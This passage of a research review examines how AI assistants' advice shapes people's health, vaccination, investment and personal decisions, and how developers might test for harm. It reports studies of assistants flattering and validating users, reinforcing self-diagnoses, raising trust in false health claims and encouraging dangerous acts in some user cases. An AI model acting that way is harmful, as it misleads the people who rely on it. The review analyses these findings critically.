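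Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four cases to six other models from early 2026. When the models saw the original wording and had to pick one of four letters, they recommended care that wasn't urgent enough 17% of the time. The figure was 21% when the cases were rewritten as a patient might write them, and 50% when the models could also answer freely. All the free answers counted as failures told the patient to be seen the same day, often with instructions to go to the emergency department if a test result was bad or symptoms returned. The scorers had to classify this as care "within 24–48 hours". The models may also have recommended somewhat different things in each format, so scoring may not explain the whole difference.

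Conditional advice can be medically sound, but it leaves the user with part of the decision. Someone told to go to hospital if her ketones are high needs to have a test, use it correctly and then go. About 60% of the free answers depended on information like this.

DHInsights reports that OpenAI objected that people are meant to use ChatGPT Health over several messages. The researchers replied that real patients would describe their symptoms less clearly than the test cases did. An assistant could make up for that by asking follow-up questions. *CARE-Bench* gave 11 models patients' messages in stages. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models asked 19% of the time without special instructions, and 33.5% of the time when told to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

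The *CARE-Bench* results can also show whether that instruction made models better at judging who needs care or only made them recommend it more readily. H is the share of cases needing professional care in which a model recommended it. F is the share of other cases in which the model recommended professional care. The last two columns are the results of applying the signal detection formulas from the third section to the published error rates.

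| | H | F | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.7% | 43.1% | 0.90 | −0.28 |
| GPT-5.5, instructed | 94.5% | 56.9% | 1.42 | −0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.8% | 61.8% | 1.24 | −0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed | 82.2% | 35.0% | 1.31 | −0.27 |
| Gemini Pro | 21.2% | 6.5% | 0.71 | +1.16 |
| Gemini Pro, instructed | 36.3% | 14.6% | 0.70 | +0.70 |

The instruction made GPT-5.5 better at telling the cases apart and more likely to recommend care. It also made Gemini Pro more likely to recommend care, but no better at telling the cases apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended care less often and judged the cases about as well as before. A developer who counted only missed cases would therefore approve of the change to Gemini Pro and reject the change to Claude Haiku.

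These figures make the models look somewhat worse than they are. In 74 of the 123 cases behind F, the right response was to ask a question first, so a recommendation to see a doctor was premature but not necessarily wrong. The researchers also limited replies to about 225 words, which may have cut off some models before they gave their advice.

What users say besides their symptoms can also change the advice they get. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, some versions of a case mentioned family or friends who played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this raised the odds of a changed recommendation almost twelvefold (95% interval about 4 to 37), and most of the changes were toward less urgent care. A woman who says her husband thinks her cough is nothing may get less urgent advice than if she had described only her symptoms.

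### When the AI agrees with a self-diagnosis

Many people have already decided what is wrong with them before they ask. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 people each read eight patient descriptions. For each description, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a short argument in a recorded AI voice, either for that diagnosis or for another one, and chose and rated their confidence again.

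Participants changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. Average confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42 when the AI agreed. It barely changed when the AI disagreed, going from 4.42 to 4.34, because confidence fell by 0.36 points among people who kept their diagnosis, while those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

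Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. The confidence ratings are consistent with that but don't establish it. The people most swayed by the AI probably switched diagnoses, so their second rating was about a different diagnosis. Those who kept their diagnosis found the AI's argument least convincing, so their small loss of confidence understates its effect. Asking everyone for the probability of all three diagnoses, before and after hearing from the AI, would show whether people respond more to agreement than to disagreement.

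The researchers had no medical training and did not treat any answer as correct, so the experiment can't show whether people switched to correct answers. They also didn't ask participants whether they would see a doctor. The extra confidence could make people more or less likely to go. A user may stop looking for other explanations and stay home if the AI agrees that their chest pain is only heartburn, but will probably call an ambulance if it agrees that the pain is a heart attack.

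The effects were similar whether the voice sounded human, with audible breaths and hesitations, or flat and mechanical. For confidence, the difference between the voices was close to zero, and the interval excludes a large difference. For changes of diagnosis, the estimate was too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

### A friendlier style and false claims

The chatbot's manner did seem to matter in an experiment with 477 American adults, which the Russian online newspaper *Vek* (2026) describes in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье*. Researchers at the University of Georgia and Pennsylvania State University told participants that they were testing a new health assistant called Aida, but everyone went through the same prepared conversation, which included false health claims. In one version, Aida greeted people, made small talk, recalled earlier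 details and displayed its replies letter by letter, while the other version had none of these features.

People who got the chatty version were less likely to see Aida as cold and mechanical, but they did not rate it as more accurate or objective. People who found Aida less cold and mechanical also trusted its answers more, including the false ones. The researchers controlled Aida's style but not how mechanical each person found it, so the link between that impression and trust is partly a correlation.

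The study also varied whether people could check the claims. A "check this information" button that did not work had almost no effect on trust. People who checked found the information much less credible, but only 61 of the 122 who were free to choose did so. A developer who adds a fact-checking button can therefore expect many users to ignore it. The report of the study mentions ratings of trust and credibility but no decisions about treatment or care, so it doesn't show that a friendlier assistant gets more people to follow bad advice.

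### From a conversation to a vaccination

Vaccination trials come closer to measuring what people do. They also make it easier to judge whether a shift helps, because health authorities recommend some vaccines for nearly everyone of a certain age. If more parents accept such a vaccine, almost all of the change is in the right direction, even if they are no better at telling who needs it.

The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) prevents most cervical cancers. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions*, recruited 930 parents in the US, the UK and Canada who were hesitant about the vaccine. One group got no message, another read official health materials, and two more talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. The reading and the chats each lasted at least three minutes. One chatbot wrote short, informal replies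 and the other used the model's usual style.

Parents initially rated their likelihood of vaccinating their child at 28 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with no message, the chatbots raised this rating by 7 to 10 points. The official materials raised it as much as the chatbot with the usual style and 5 points more than the informal chatbot. After 45 days, the materials still had an effect of about 7 points, but neither chatbot had a detectable effect. No group reported more vaccinations or clicked more often on a link to book a pharmacy appointment than the parents who got no message.

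ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) summarises the final version of the study, which included 1,297 parents. In that version, the informal chatbot had an effect after 15 days, which the preprint had not found, but the effect was gone by day 45. Reported vaccinations still did not rise.

The comparison group made a large difference to how effective the chatbots looked. Sehgal and colleagues point to an earlier trial in which a chatbot beat an official brochure by about 4 points. Parents in that trial had to spend only one minute on the brochure but talked to the chatbot for an average of 12 minutes.

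A larger trial in China found almost the reverse pattern, with more action but no rise in stated willingness. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, 2025) reports on 2,671 parents of girls in 180 school classes. The researchers randomly assigned each class to either two weeks of access to a vaccine chatbot or the usual local health promotion.

| After two weeks | Chatbot | Usual promotion |
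|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Vaccination booked but not yet received | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Consulted a health professional about it | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Willing to vaccinate (before the trial) | 70.9% (74.3%) | 68.1% (72.1%) |

The headline figures, 7.1% in the chatbot group and 1.8% in the other, are mostly bookings. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other had been vaccinated, and the figures rely on parents' reports. About 19% of parents in each group dropped out. If none of them booked or got a vaccination for their daughters, the figures would be 5.7% and 1.5%, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the gap.

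About three-quarters of these parents were willing from the start, whereas Sehgal and colleagues had recruited hesitant ones. The chatbot may therefore have helped willing parents to act, much as the AI in the petition experiments increased signing mainly among supporters. That fits the threshold route, but the parents also learned more about HPV, with scores on a 10-point test rising by 0.7 points more than the other group's. Many also asked about prices, appointments and where to find the vaccine. A parent who learns how to book has gained useful information, even if her opinion of the vaccine stays the same.

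The rise in consultations is the most encouraging result, because these parents checked more after talking to a chatbot, rather than feeling confident enough to check less. Far fewer parents went on to book the vaccine, perhaps because they had to pay $48 to $183 a dose themselves and the version most of them wanted was in short supply.

The trial can't show that the conversations caused the whole effect. Parents in the chatbot group also got regular reminders about the chatbot, which may have kept them thinking about the vaccine. The published figures imply that 69 of the 1,051 parents with a confirmed conversation (6.6%) booked or got a vaccination, compared with 23 of the 243 parents in the same group without one (9.5%). Some of those 243 probably did use the chatbot, because the researchers could not match every account to a parent and other relatives sometimes logged in. But if many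 did not, the reminders may have caused part of the effect. A third group that got equally frequent reminders about an ordinary leaflet would separate the effect of the conversations from that of the reminders.

In a similar trial for symptoms, researchers could recruit people with a new cough or lump, randomly give some of them an assistant, and check clinic records to see who attended. They would then have to examine everyone, including those who stayed home, because a count of appointments wouldn't show which visits were needed or who missed a visit they needed.

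## What happens to people's decisions outside experiments?

Some parents in the Chinese vaccine trial made real bookings, but most of the decisions described so far were confined to the study. Four kinds of evidence cover what people do in their own lives, and each leaves out something different.

| Evidence | What researchers can count | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| A trial with a follow-up survey | How many people in each group say they acted on advice | Whether they really did, and what they would have done without it |
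| Chats linked to account records | What people bought before and after they started using an assistant | What they believed, and why they started when they did |
| Chat logs | How many conversations contain signs of trouble | Most of what happened after the user stopped typing |
| Individual cases | What reportedly happened to one person | How many people had a similar conversation and a different outcome |

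### Advice that people say they followed

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Each participant picked health, careers or relationships and answered some questions about it. Eight randomly chosen groups then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem in that area with GPT-4o. The model's instructions varied in whether they stressed safety, asked for actionable advice, and included the participant's personal details. A ninth group talked to the same model about hobbies. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed the advice.

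In the eight advice groups, 75.6% said they had tried the chatbot's suggestion, as did 59.5% of the people who had talked about hobbies. This suggests many people will try a chatbot's suggestion, or at least say they did, whatever the subject. The 16-point gap is hard to interpret because the groups got different advice. Random assignment made the people comparable, but not the actions suggested to them, such as talking to a manager or trying a new watercolour technique.

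The follow-through rate also includes people who would have done the same thing anyway. Someone who already planned to see a physiotherapist would count as having followed the model's advice if it recommended a visit and they went. To measure whether the advice changed decisions, the researchers would need another group that described the same kinds of problem but got no advice. They would also have to ask both groups about specific actions, such as whether they had seen a physiotherapist.

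This problem affects the comparison between models with and without personal details less, since both groups discussed the same kinds of issue. When the model had the details, 77.7% of people said they followed the advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. The difference is small, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 8 points.

### Did people follow risky advice as readily?

Luettgau and colleagues had a language model score the stakes of each conversation's advice, based on how consequential the action was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and the researchers found no clear relationship between the stakes of the advice and whether people followed it. People followed advice most often for problems of medium severity and least often for the most severe ones, though the rate for those was still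 62%. Participants who discussed health followed advice more often (73.0%) than those who discussed relationships (70.5%) or careers (64.8%).

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users did not adjust their reliance on the advice to the stakes, but the data support a weaker claim. Participants were estimated to follow advice less often when the stakes were higher, with an uncertainty interval that only just included zero, and most of them brought fairly low-stakes problems. The researchers also could not assign stakes at random, so the people who got high-stakes advice may have differed from the others, for instance in how ready they were to change something.

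It isn't obvious that people should follow high-stakes advice less often. If the possible loss and the possible gain both double, how confident someone should be in the advice before acting doesn't change. Advice to get a lump examined has high stakes, and most people should follow it. Higher stakes make it more worthwhile to check the advice first, though, and an action that can't be reversed may have a larger possible loss without a larger possible gain. A survey that asked whether people sought a second opinion before acting would be a better test of whether they treat serious advice differently.

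Some of the correlations may help explain why people acted on advice. They were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, perhaps because the model had suggested something they hadn't considered. Sycophancy as a whole did not predict whether people followed advice, but in an exploratory analysis of its components, more flattery and more validation-seeking were each associated with higher rates of following it.

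### No lasting gain in well-being

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and life satisfaction into one well-being score. Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to −0.02 on this scale (interval −0.07 to 0.04). On short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety, about 6 to 8% of people in each group had got meaningfully worse, with no clear difference between groups.

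People who followed the advice improved more than people who did not. The same was true of people who followed advice about their hobbies, so the difference may reflect what kind of person acts on suggestions.

Everyone talked to GPT-4o, so this null result doesn't show whether either of the two kinds of chat was better than none. Well-being after three weeks is also a poor measure of whether a decision was good. A man who gets his blood pressure checked and starts treatment may avoid a stroke ten years later, but in the meantime he has a diagnosis to worry about.

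The trial also cannot show what happens when people receive dangerous advice, because a second model screened every reply and blocked any that looked harmful. Without this screening, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have received at least one potentially harmful reply.

### Linking what investors asked to what they bought

Account records avoid the problem of self-report, unlike the survey of household spending after AI advice. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, used data from Mezzi, an American wealth-management platform that added an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. She could see investors' questions, the assistant's answers and the investors' later trades. Gupta (2026), who supervised Baldinger's doctorate, reports in *Your Portfolio on AI* that the data contain 70,000 question-and-answer pairs and cover all the accounts that investors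 had linked, including those at other institutions.

Baldinger could not randomly assign the assistant, so she used the fact that investors started using it at different times. This method is called a staggered difference-in-differences design. In its simplest form,

effect = (change among investors who started) − (change over the same months among investors who had not)

Suppose one group starts in March and another in September. Between February and April, index funds rise from 30% to 42% of the first group's purchases. The second group has not started yet, but its share also rises, from 32% to 36%, perhaps because the stock market has been rough. The estimated effect is 12 − 4 = 8 percentage points. The groups' initial shares can differ, but the calculation assumes that both shares would have changed by the same amount without the assistant.

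The estimate is more credible because the groups started on many different dates. A market crash in March could explain why one group changed its purchases that month, but it can't easily explain why each group changed its purchases in the month it started.

Baldinger found that adopting the assistant raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. Gupta describes this measure as the index-fund share of new purchases and puts the rise at about 23% of its earlier average, which implies that the share rose from roughly 33% to 41%. Before they adopted the assistant, adopters had not been moving toward index funds faster than others. The change appeared in the month of adoption and was still there nine months later.

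### Less of a risk that doesn't pay

An investor who owns five technology stocks takes two kinds of risk. Her stocks may fall with the whole market, and any one of the five companies may do badly for its own reasons. Investors can expect higher returns for bearing market risk, but in standard finance theory they get nothing extra for bearing company-specific risk, because anyone can remove most of it by owning shares in more companies.

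Baldinger measures the cost as return loss, the expected return an investor gives up by being poorly diversified at a given level of risk. If the five stocks have an expected return of 5% a year, and a diversified portfolio with equally large swings in value has one of 7%, the return loss is 2 percentage points, or 200 basis points. Adoption cut return loss by 43 basis points on average and by 101 among investors with less diversified portfolios. On $100,000, those reductions are worth $430 and $1,010 a year. These expected gains depend on assumptions about future returns, so investors have not necessarily earned this money.

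Most financial economists would call this shift away from risk an improvement, and it doesn't require any change in risk preference. An investor who learns that she can drop company-specific risk without giving up expected return has a good reason to switch from single stocks to index funds, even if she is as willing to gamble as before. We also can't tell from the switch how much risk she takes in total, because she might move money from her savings account into the market at the same time.

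On average, the assistant did not make investors more confident in picking stocks, and it did not just sycophantically approve their existing plans and change nothing. Baldinger had considered these two other possibilities before looking at the data. Investors asked about buying a fund in only 3.5% of their questions, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of its answers. This fits the laboratory finding that ordinary assistants raise points both for and against the user's leaning. Some investors could still have become bolder stock pickers without it showing in the averages.

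### Did the assistant cause the change?

The main threat to Baldinger's result is self-selection. A woman who decides to sort out her finances might start asking an assistant questions and buying index funds in the same week, both because of that decision. The lack of an earlier trend doesn't rule this out, because a sudden decision wouldn't produce one.

A change that the investors did not choose provides a better test. Gupta reports that the platform rewrote the assistant's instructions in December 2025 to encourage it to recommend specific investments, then reversed the decision in January 2026. The share of answers with an explicit recommendation to buy rose from 18% to 33% and then fell to 6%. Funds' share of purchases rose by 8 percentage points and then fell by the same amount.

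Many users' resolutions are unlikely to have come and gone on those dates by coincidence, so this is good evidence that the recommendations themselves affected purchases. However, there were only two changes in two months, both around the turn of the year, when investors often trade for tax reasons. The sizes of the changes don't match perfectly either. Recommendations rose by 15 points and then fell by 27, so if each one had the same effect, purchases of funds should have fallen by more than they rose.

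Gupta also reports that when an answer recommended buying, investors did so within ten trading days 36% of the time. That figure includes purchases they would have made anyway, such as a regular monthly payment into the same fund, so it overstates how often the assistant changed a decision.

Investors more often followed answers that referred to their own holdings, while other personal information had no detectable effect. Gupta thinks this explains why the assistant succeeded where years of general advice from finance professors had not. That's plausible, and the effect of personal details in Luettgau and colleagues' trial is consistent with it. But the assistant may have referred to holdings most often when people asked detailed questions, and those people may already have been close to buying.

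### One platform, one kind of question

People who link all their accounts to a wealth-management platform are probably more interested in their finances than most investors. The platform also gave the model their holdings and wrote its instructions, so they got a different service from someone who asks an ordinary chatbot which stock will go up.

Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected daily stock recommendations from several language models and found that they formed undiversified portfolios. The models favored large companies whose shares had recently risen, and chose stocks mainly by how much media attention the companies received. The portfolios did not appear to earn significantly more than comparable investments. So a model may recommend an index fund to one investor and five fashionable stocks to another, depending on how each phrases the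 question. Baldinger's result applies to the mix of questions on Mezzi, and the effect might be the opposite on a platform for day traders.

ChatGPT outages let researchers look beyond a single platform, since investors don't choose when the service fails. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a study that used ChatGPT to rate the tone of companies' earnings calls. Small investors' trades followed those ratings, and the link almost vanished during outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by He, also uses outages. It finds that ChatGPT leads small investors to make similar trades at the same time, and does not interpret this as better-informed pricing.

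These studies cover far more trading than Baldinger's does, but they can't link individual trades to conversations. The same is true of the market-level results in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026). The sentiment of AI answers was correlated with unusual stock returns on the same day, especially when users had rated the answers positively. Investors may have acted on the answers, or the same news may have affected both the answers and investors' trades.

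Herding could also cause problems, even when each investor's decision would be good on its own. In Baldinger's data, 54% of the assistant's recommendations were for a single Vanguard fund that tracks the whole American stock market. Few economists would object to that fund, but the same concentration in a small company's stock could push its price well above what the company is worth.

### Searching 1.5 million conversations for regret

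Trading records show only trades. For most personal decisions, the nearest thing to a record is the chat itself. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic study from the first section, examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

The researchers wanted to know how often a conversation leads people to act against their own values. Because a transcript rarely shows what those values are, they measured the potential for this instead. A conversation has action distortion potential when a user largely hands the AI decisions or actions that depend on personal values, such as whether to leave a partner or what to write to a sister after a fight. Asking for help with a spreadsheet formula doesn't count, because it doesn't depend on personal values.

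| Level | What the user does |
|---|---|
| None | Keeps control, or asks only for technical or low-stakes help |
| Mild | Asks for direction on small decisions, such as whether to send a message now |
| Moderate | Regularly hands over some significant decisions |
| Severe | Hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

The researchers first used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to discard irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest for their potential to distort users' actions, beliefs and value judgments. If a conversation reached the moderate level, Opus also checked for signs that the harm had happened. For actions, these were mainly remarks showing that the user had done something and regretted it. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

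Checks against human ratings were encouraging but fairly lenient. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale, but a model that always answered "mild" would also be within one level for every conversation that people hadn't rated severe. The first filter kept almost 90% of the conversations that should have gone through.

### What does 0.018% mean?

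Sharma and colleagues found that about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%, with a 95% interval from 0.016% to 0.021%) contained signs that someone had taken a distorted action. About 720 (0.048%) contained signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief, and often acted on it. The method detected no cases in which someone had adopted a distorted value judgment.

These shares are small, but they can still amount to many conversations. If people had 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, a figure the researchers use as an illustration, 0.018% would be 18,000 a day.

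The researchers think their figures are probably a lower bound. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it could detect that a user regretted sending a message only if they returned to the same conversation and mentioned it. It would miss someone who took advice in one chat and complained about it in another. Many people wouldn't bother to mention their regret at all, and others might not realise for years that they had acted against their own values.

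Those are good reasons to expect undercounting, but classifier mistakes could also cause overcounting. If 30,000 conversations reached the last step and the classifier wrongly found a regretted action in one in 200 of them, that would produce 150 false cases, more than half of the 270. The published interval doesn't cover this kind of error, because it reflects only chance variation from sampling conversations. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

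Rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of harm, compared with about 5% for health and wellness and less than 1% for software development. Signs of actual harm followed a similar pattern at far lower levels. Software accounted for around 40% of conversations, so the overall average understates the risk for someone who uses an assistant mainly to talk about their marriage.

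The 0.018% could include cautious actions, such as sending a meek apology that one doesn't mean, as well as bold ones, such as sending an angry message to a parent, so it is not a rate of excessive risk-taking. The method also looks for actions that went wrong, so the figure would leave out a conversation in which an assistant drafted a difficult letter that the user was glad to have sent. The study therefore can't show whether such conversations help more people than they harm.

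### Users liked these conversations until they regretted them

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 Claude interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, interactions with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average.

Ratings were well below average, however, for conversations with signs that the person had acted against their own values. This is partly a result of the method, because the classifier identified these conversations by expressions of regret, and people who regret what they did are unlikely to give the conversation a thumbs up. When someone had adopted a distorted belief, ratings stayed above average, presumably because most of these users still believed it.

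The ratings don't show that people prefer to hand over their decisions, because only some users leave ratings and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that asked what they wanted. A simpler explanation is that a finished message is more useful at that moment than a question. Still, someone who looked only at ratings given before the consequences arrived would think well of conversations that some users later regretted.

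In the same data, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025. Newer Claude models came out at about that time, but the people who leave ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to bring personal problems to an assistant. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

### What a single case can establish

Some of the most serious reports are about individuals, such as Eugene Torres, whose story appears in the section on confidence. Luettgau and colleagues mention prominent cases alleging that AI conversations contributed to psychotic episodes or suicide. Sharma and colleagues summarise about 50 conversations in which users came to believe elaborate falsehoods, such as that intelligence agencies were watching them. Some of these users appeared to have ended relationships or sent confrontational messages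 as a result, and reported consequences included lost money and legal trouble.

Each of these accounts combines several claims that need different evidence. A complete chat log can show what the assistant wrote, including any warnings that a shorter extract leaves out, and medical, bank or police records can show what the person did. Neither can show that the person would have acted differently without the conversation, which is the most important claim here and the hardest to prove.

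Filing a lawsuit doesn't settle these questions, because the complaint is only one side's account. An American judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at the outset generally assumes that the alleged facts are true, so a refusal to dismiss isn't a finding that they are. A settlement usually leaves the facts undecided too. Lawsuits can still help researchers, because a court can order a company to hand over full logs that no outsider would otherwise see.

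Stories of rescue need the same care. Suppose a man writes that a chatbot told him to go to hospital with stomach pain, and that surgeons removed his appendix that night. A researcher could confirm the operation from hospital records and the advice from the chat log. But if the pain was getting worse by the hour, he might have gone anyway, and the advice would have got him there an hour sooner at most.

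Even when every detail is confirmed, individual cases can't show how common such outcomes are. Ten news stories of rescue and ten of harm could come from 1,000 rescues and 100 harms, if newspapers report one rescue in 100 and one harm in ten. If those rates were reversed, the same 20 stories would come from 100 rescues and 1,000 harms.

Some outcomes of AI conversations rarely make the news. A woman who goes to an emergency department on an assistant's advice and turns out to have indigestion has little to tell a reporter. If an assistant reassures a woman about a symptom that turns out to be serious, her family may never learn that she consulted one.

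Assistants have so many users that harm will also often follow a conversation by coincidence. If a billion people use assistants in a given week, and one in 100,000 of them would have had a crisis that week regardless, then 10,000 people will have a crisis soon after using an assistant that had nothing to do with it. A log in which the assistant encouraged the harmful act makes coincidence less likely, but it doesn't show how much the encouragement contributed.

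Case reports cover situations that trials can't. Luettgau and colleagues limited their study to a single 20-minute conversation with members of the general public, partly for ethical reasons, and no ethics board would let researchers randomly assign people in crisis to months of encouragement from a chatbot. Their finding that people were no worse off after three weeks therefore doesn't contradict reports of harm from long conversations with vulnerable users. One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that an assistant never encourages a dangerous act, and researchers can use the conversation log to see which messages came just before the person decided.

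## How could a developer test a model for this before release?

Chat logs and case reports show harm only after it has happened. To look for it before release, a developer can give the model fixed prompts, have it talk to simulated users, or run a trial with people. Monitoring after release can catch some of what these tests miss.

| Method | What the developer observes | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
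| Fixed prompts, with another model as judge | What the model writes in reply to set messages | How anyone would respond |
| Simulated users | How the model behaves over a whole conversation | Whether real people would say and do the same |
| Human trials | What people believe and choose afterwards, compared with a control group | Rare harms, and the effects of months of use |
| Monitoring after release | Real conversations in very large numbers | What users would have done otherwise, and usually what they did next |

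The first two methods are practical to repeat for every draft of a model. A trial can take thousands of participants, so a developer would probably run one only on the version it plans to release.

### A model's own appetite for risk

In the simplest fixed-prompt tests, the model itself makes a choice involving risk. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) includes prompts that cast the model as a financial adviser acting for a user, or as an agent choosing between a safe plan and a riskier one with a higher expected value.

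Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, in *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, gave language models a standard series of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. The safer lottery has the higher average payoff in the first four choices. In the fifth, it is an even chance of $2.00 or $1.60, worth $1.80 on average, while the riskier one is an even chance of $3.85 or $0.10, worth about $1.98. A model that chooses only by average payoff should therefore switch to the riskier lottery at the fifth choice. Many models did roughly that, and often justified it by calculating the expected values.

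The researchers also told the models to act as a very cautious person or as a thrill-seeker. Most changed their choices to match, but a small Llama model barely reacted, and DeepSeek-chat took more risk when told to be cautious. Mazyaki and colleagues see the ability to adopt a user's attitude to risk as a strength, because an assistant that can't do this can't represent that user well. But it could also lead an assistant to recommend long shots to anyone who calls himself a gambler.

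*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models have moved toward risk neutrality. The researchers offered models either a 50% chance of 20 tokens or a sure amount, and looked for the sure amount at which each model switched. A risk-neutral model would switch at 10 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at about 9.5 whether it was choosing for itself, another AI or a human, which is as close to neutral as the test's one-token steps could show. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.1 when choosing for itself and at 8.0 when choosing for a human. Opus 5 was also more cautious with larger sums. To avoid the risk, it would accept about 5% less than the gamble's average value when that average was $10, and about 15% less when it was $10 million. A developer who tested it only with small sums would underestimate its caution with large ones.

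In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) measured models' beliefs about danger separately from their readiness to act. Six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone, triaged patients and invested money. In each task, they rated the danger before choosing how boldly to act. Five of the models kept nearly the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The paper's statistic for perfect agreement across tasks excludes Grok 4, so it overstates how well one task predicts another.

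These tests are at best a proxy for a model's effect on users. A model's advice can differ from its own choices. In the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues, the model gave away far more when it decided alone than it recommended to participants. The same advice can also move people in different directions, since a risk-neutral assistant might make a timid saver bolder and a reckless one more careful. A user who asks about a cough also doesn't supply the odds and payoffs a model needs to calculate an expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that lottery answers may not predict how models behave in more realistic settings.

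A better fixed prompt would be a message from someone who is hesitating, such as the investor's question about his token. A judge model could then count how often the replies mention the possible loss, suggest a check or praise the user's judgment. Researchers have to validate the judge first, which takes a lot of human work. For theirs, Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 labels from crowd-workers, plus others from experts, on 499 replies. They then used the judge only for conversations about policy, the subject they had checked.

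### Do simulated users respond like real ones?

Developers usually simulate a user by prompting a language model to play one. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also describes UserLM, a model trained on the users' side of real chats, which writes more realistic messages than a prompted model does.

Either way, the developer needs evidence that the simulation behaves like a person. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reported that direct comparisons between simulated and real users were scarce. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) has since compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more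 positive feedback than people did. Simulators that ran on more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. Combining simulators whose behaviour differed in complementary ways narrowed the gap.

Neither comparison covered decisions about risk, but the manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues comes closer. With both simulated users and real people, the model used more manipulative tactics under the manipulation prompt than under the goal-only one, though two prompts are too few to show that simulations usually get the ranking right. Under each prompt, the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic was more than twice as high with simulated users as with real people. The researchers think the simulated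 participants probably behaved differently from the real ones, which would change how the model replied.

Those figures describe what the model wrote. It is harder to tell whether simulated users change their minds when real ones do. A developer could test this by repeating a finished human experiment with simulated users, and the 30 decisions that Conlon and Schwardmann studied would suit this well. If simulated users shifted most on the tasks where real participants did, the developer would have some reason to trust the simulation on a new task. The human results would have to be absent from the simulator's training data, because otherwise it might repeat the published findings. Until someone runs this test, simulated users are more useful for finding bad replies than for estimating how many people would act on them.

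### How many people does a trial need?

Suppose 40% of people take a certain risk without talking to an assistant, and a developer wants to detect a rise to 45%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.40 and p₂ is 0.45. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530 people per group, so a trial with an assistant group and a no-chat control would need about 3,060 people. Testing whether the effect is 5 points larger for one half of users than for the other, such as anxious users compared with calm ones, would take about four times as many people.

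A trial of this size can measure effects on common decisions but is nearly useless for rare disasters. If none of the 1,530 people in the assistant group came to serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/1,530, or about one in 500. At that rate, almost 200,000 out of 100 million users would be harmed. To detect an increase in some severe harm from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, a trial would need about 235,000 people per group. An ethics board would also expect researchers to stop the trial when participants started getting hurt.

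Usage records are large enough to contain such cases. Anthropic's classifier found signs of regretted actions in hundreds of conversations in the company's full sample. At that rate, about three in four samples of 1,530 conversations would contain none. But the records lack a comparison group, so a developer can't tell from them how many of these people would have acted the same way without the assistant.

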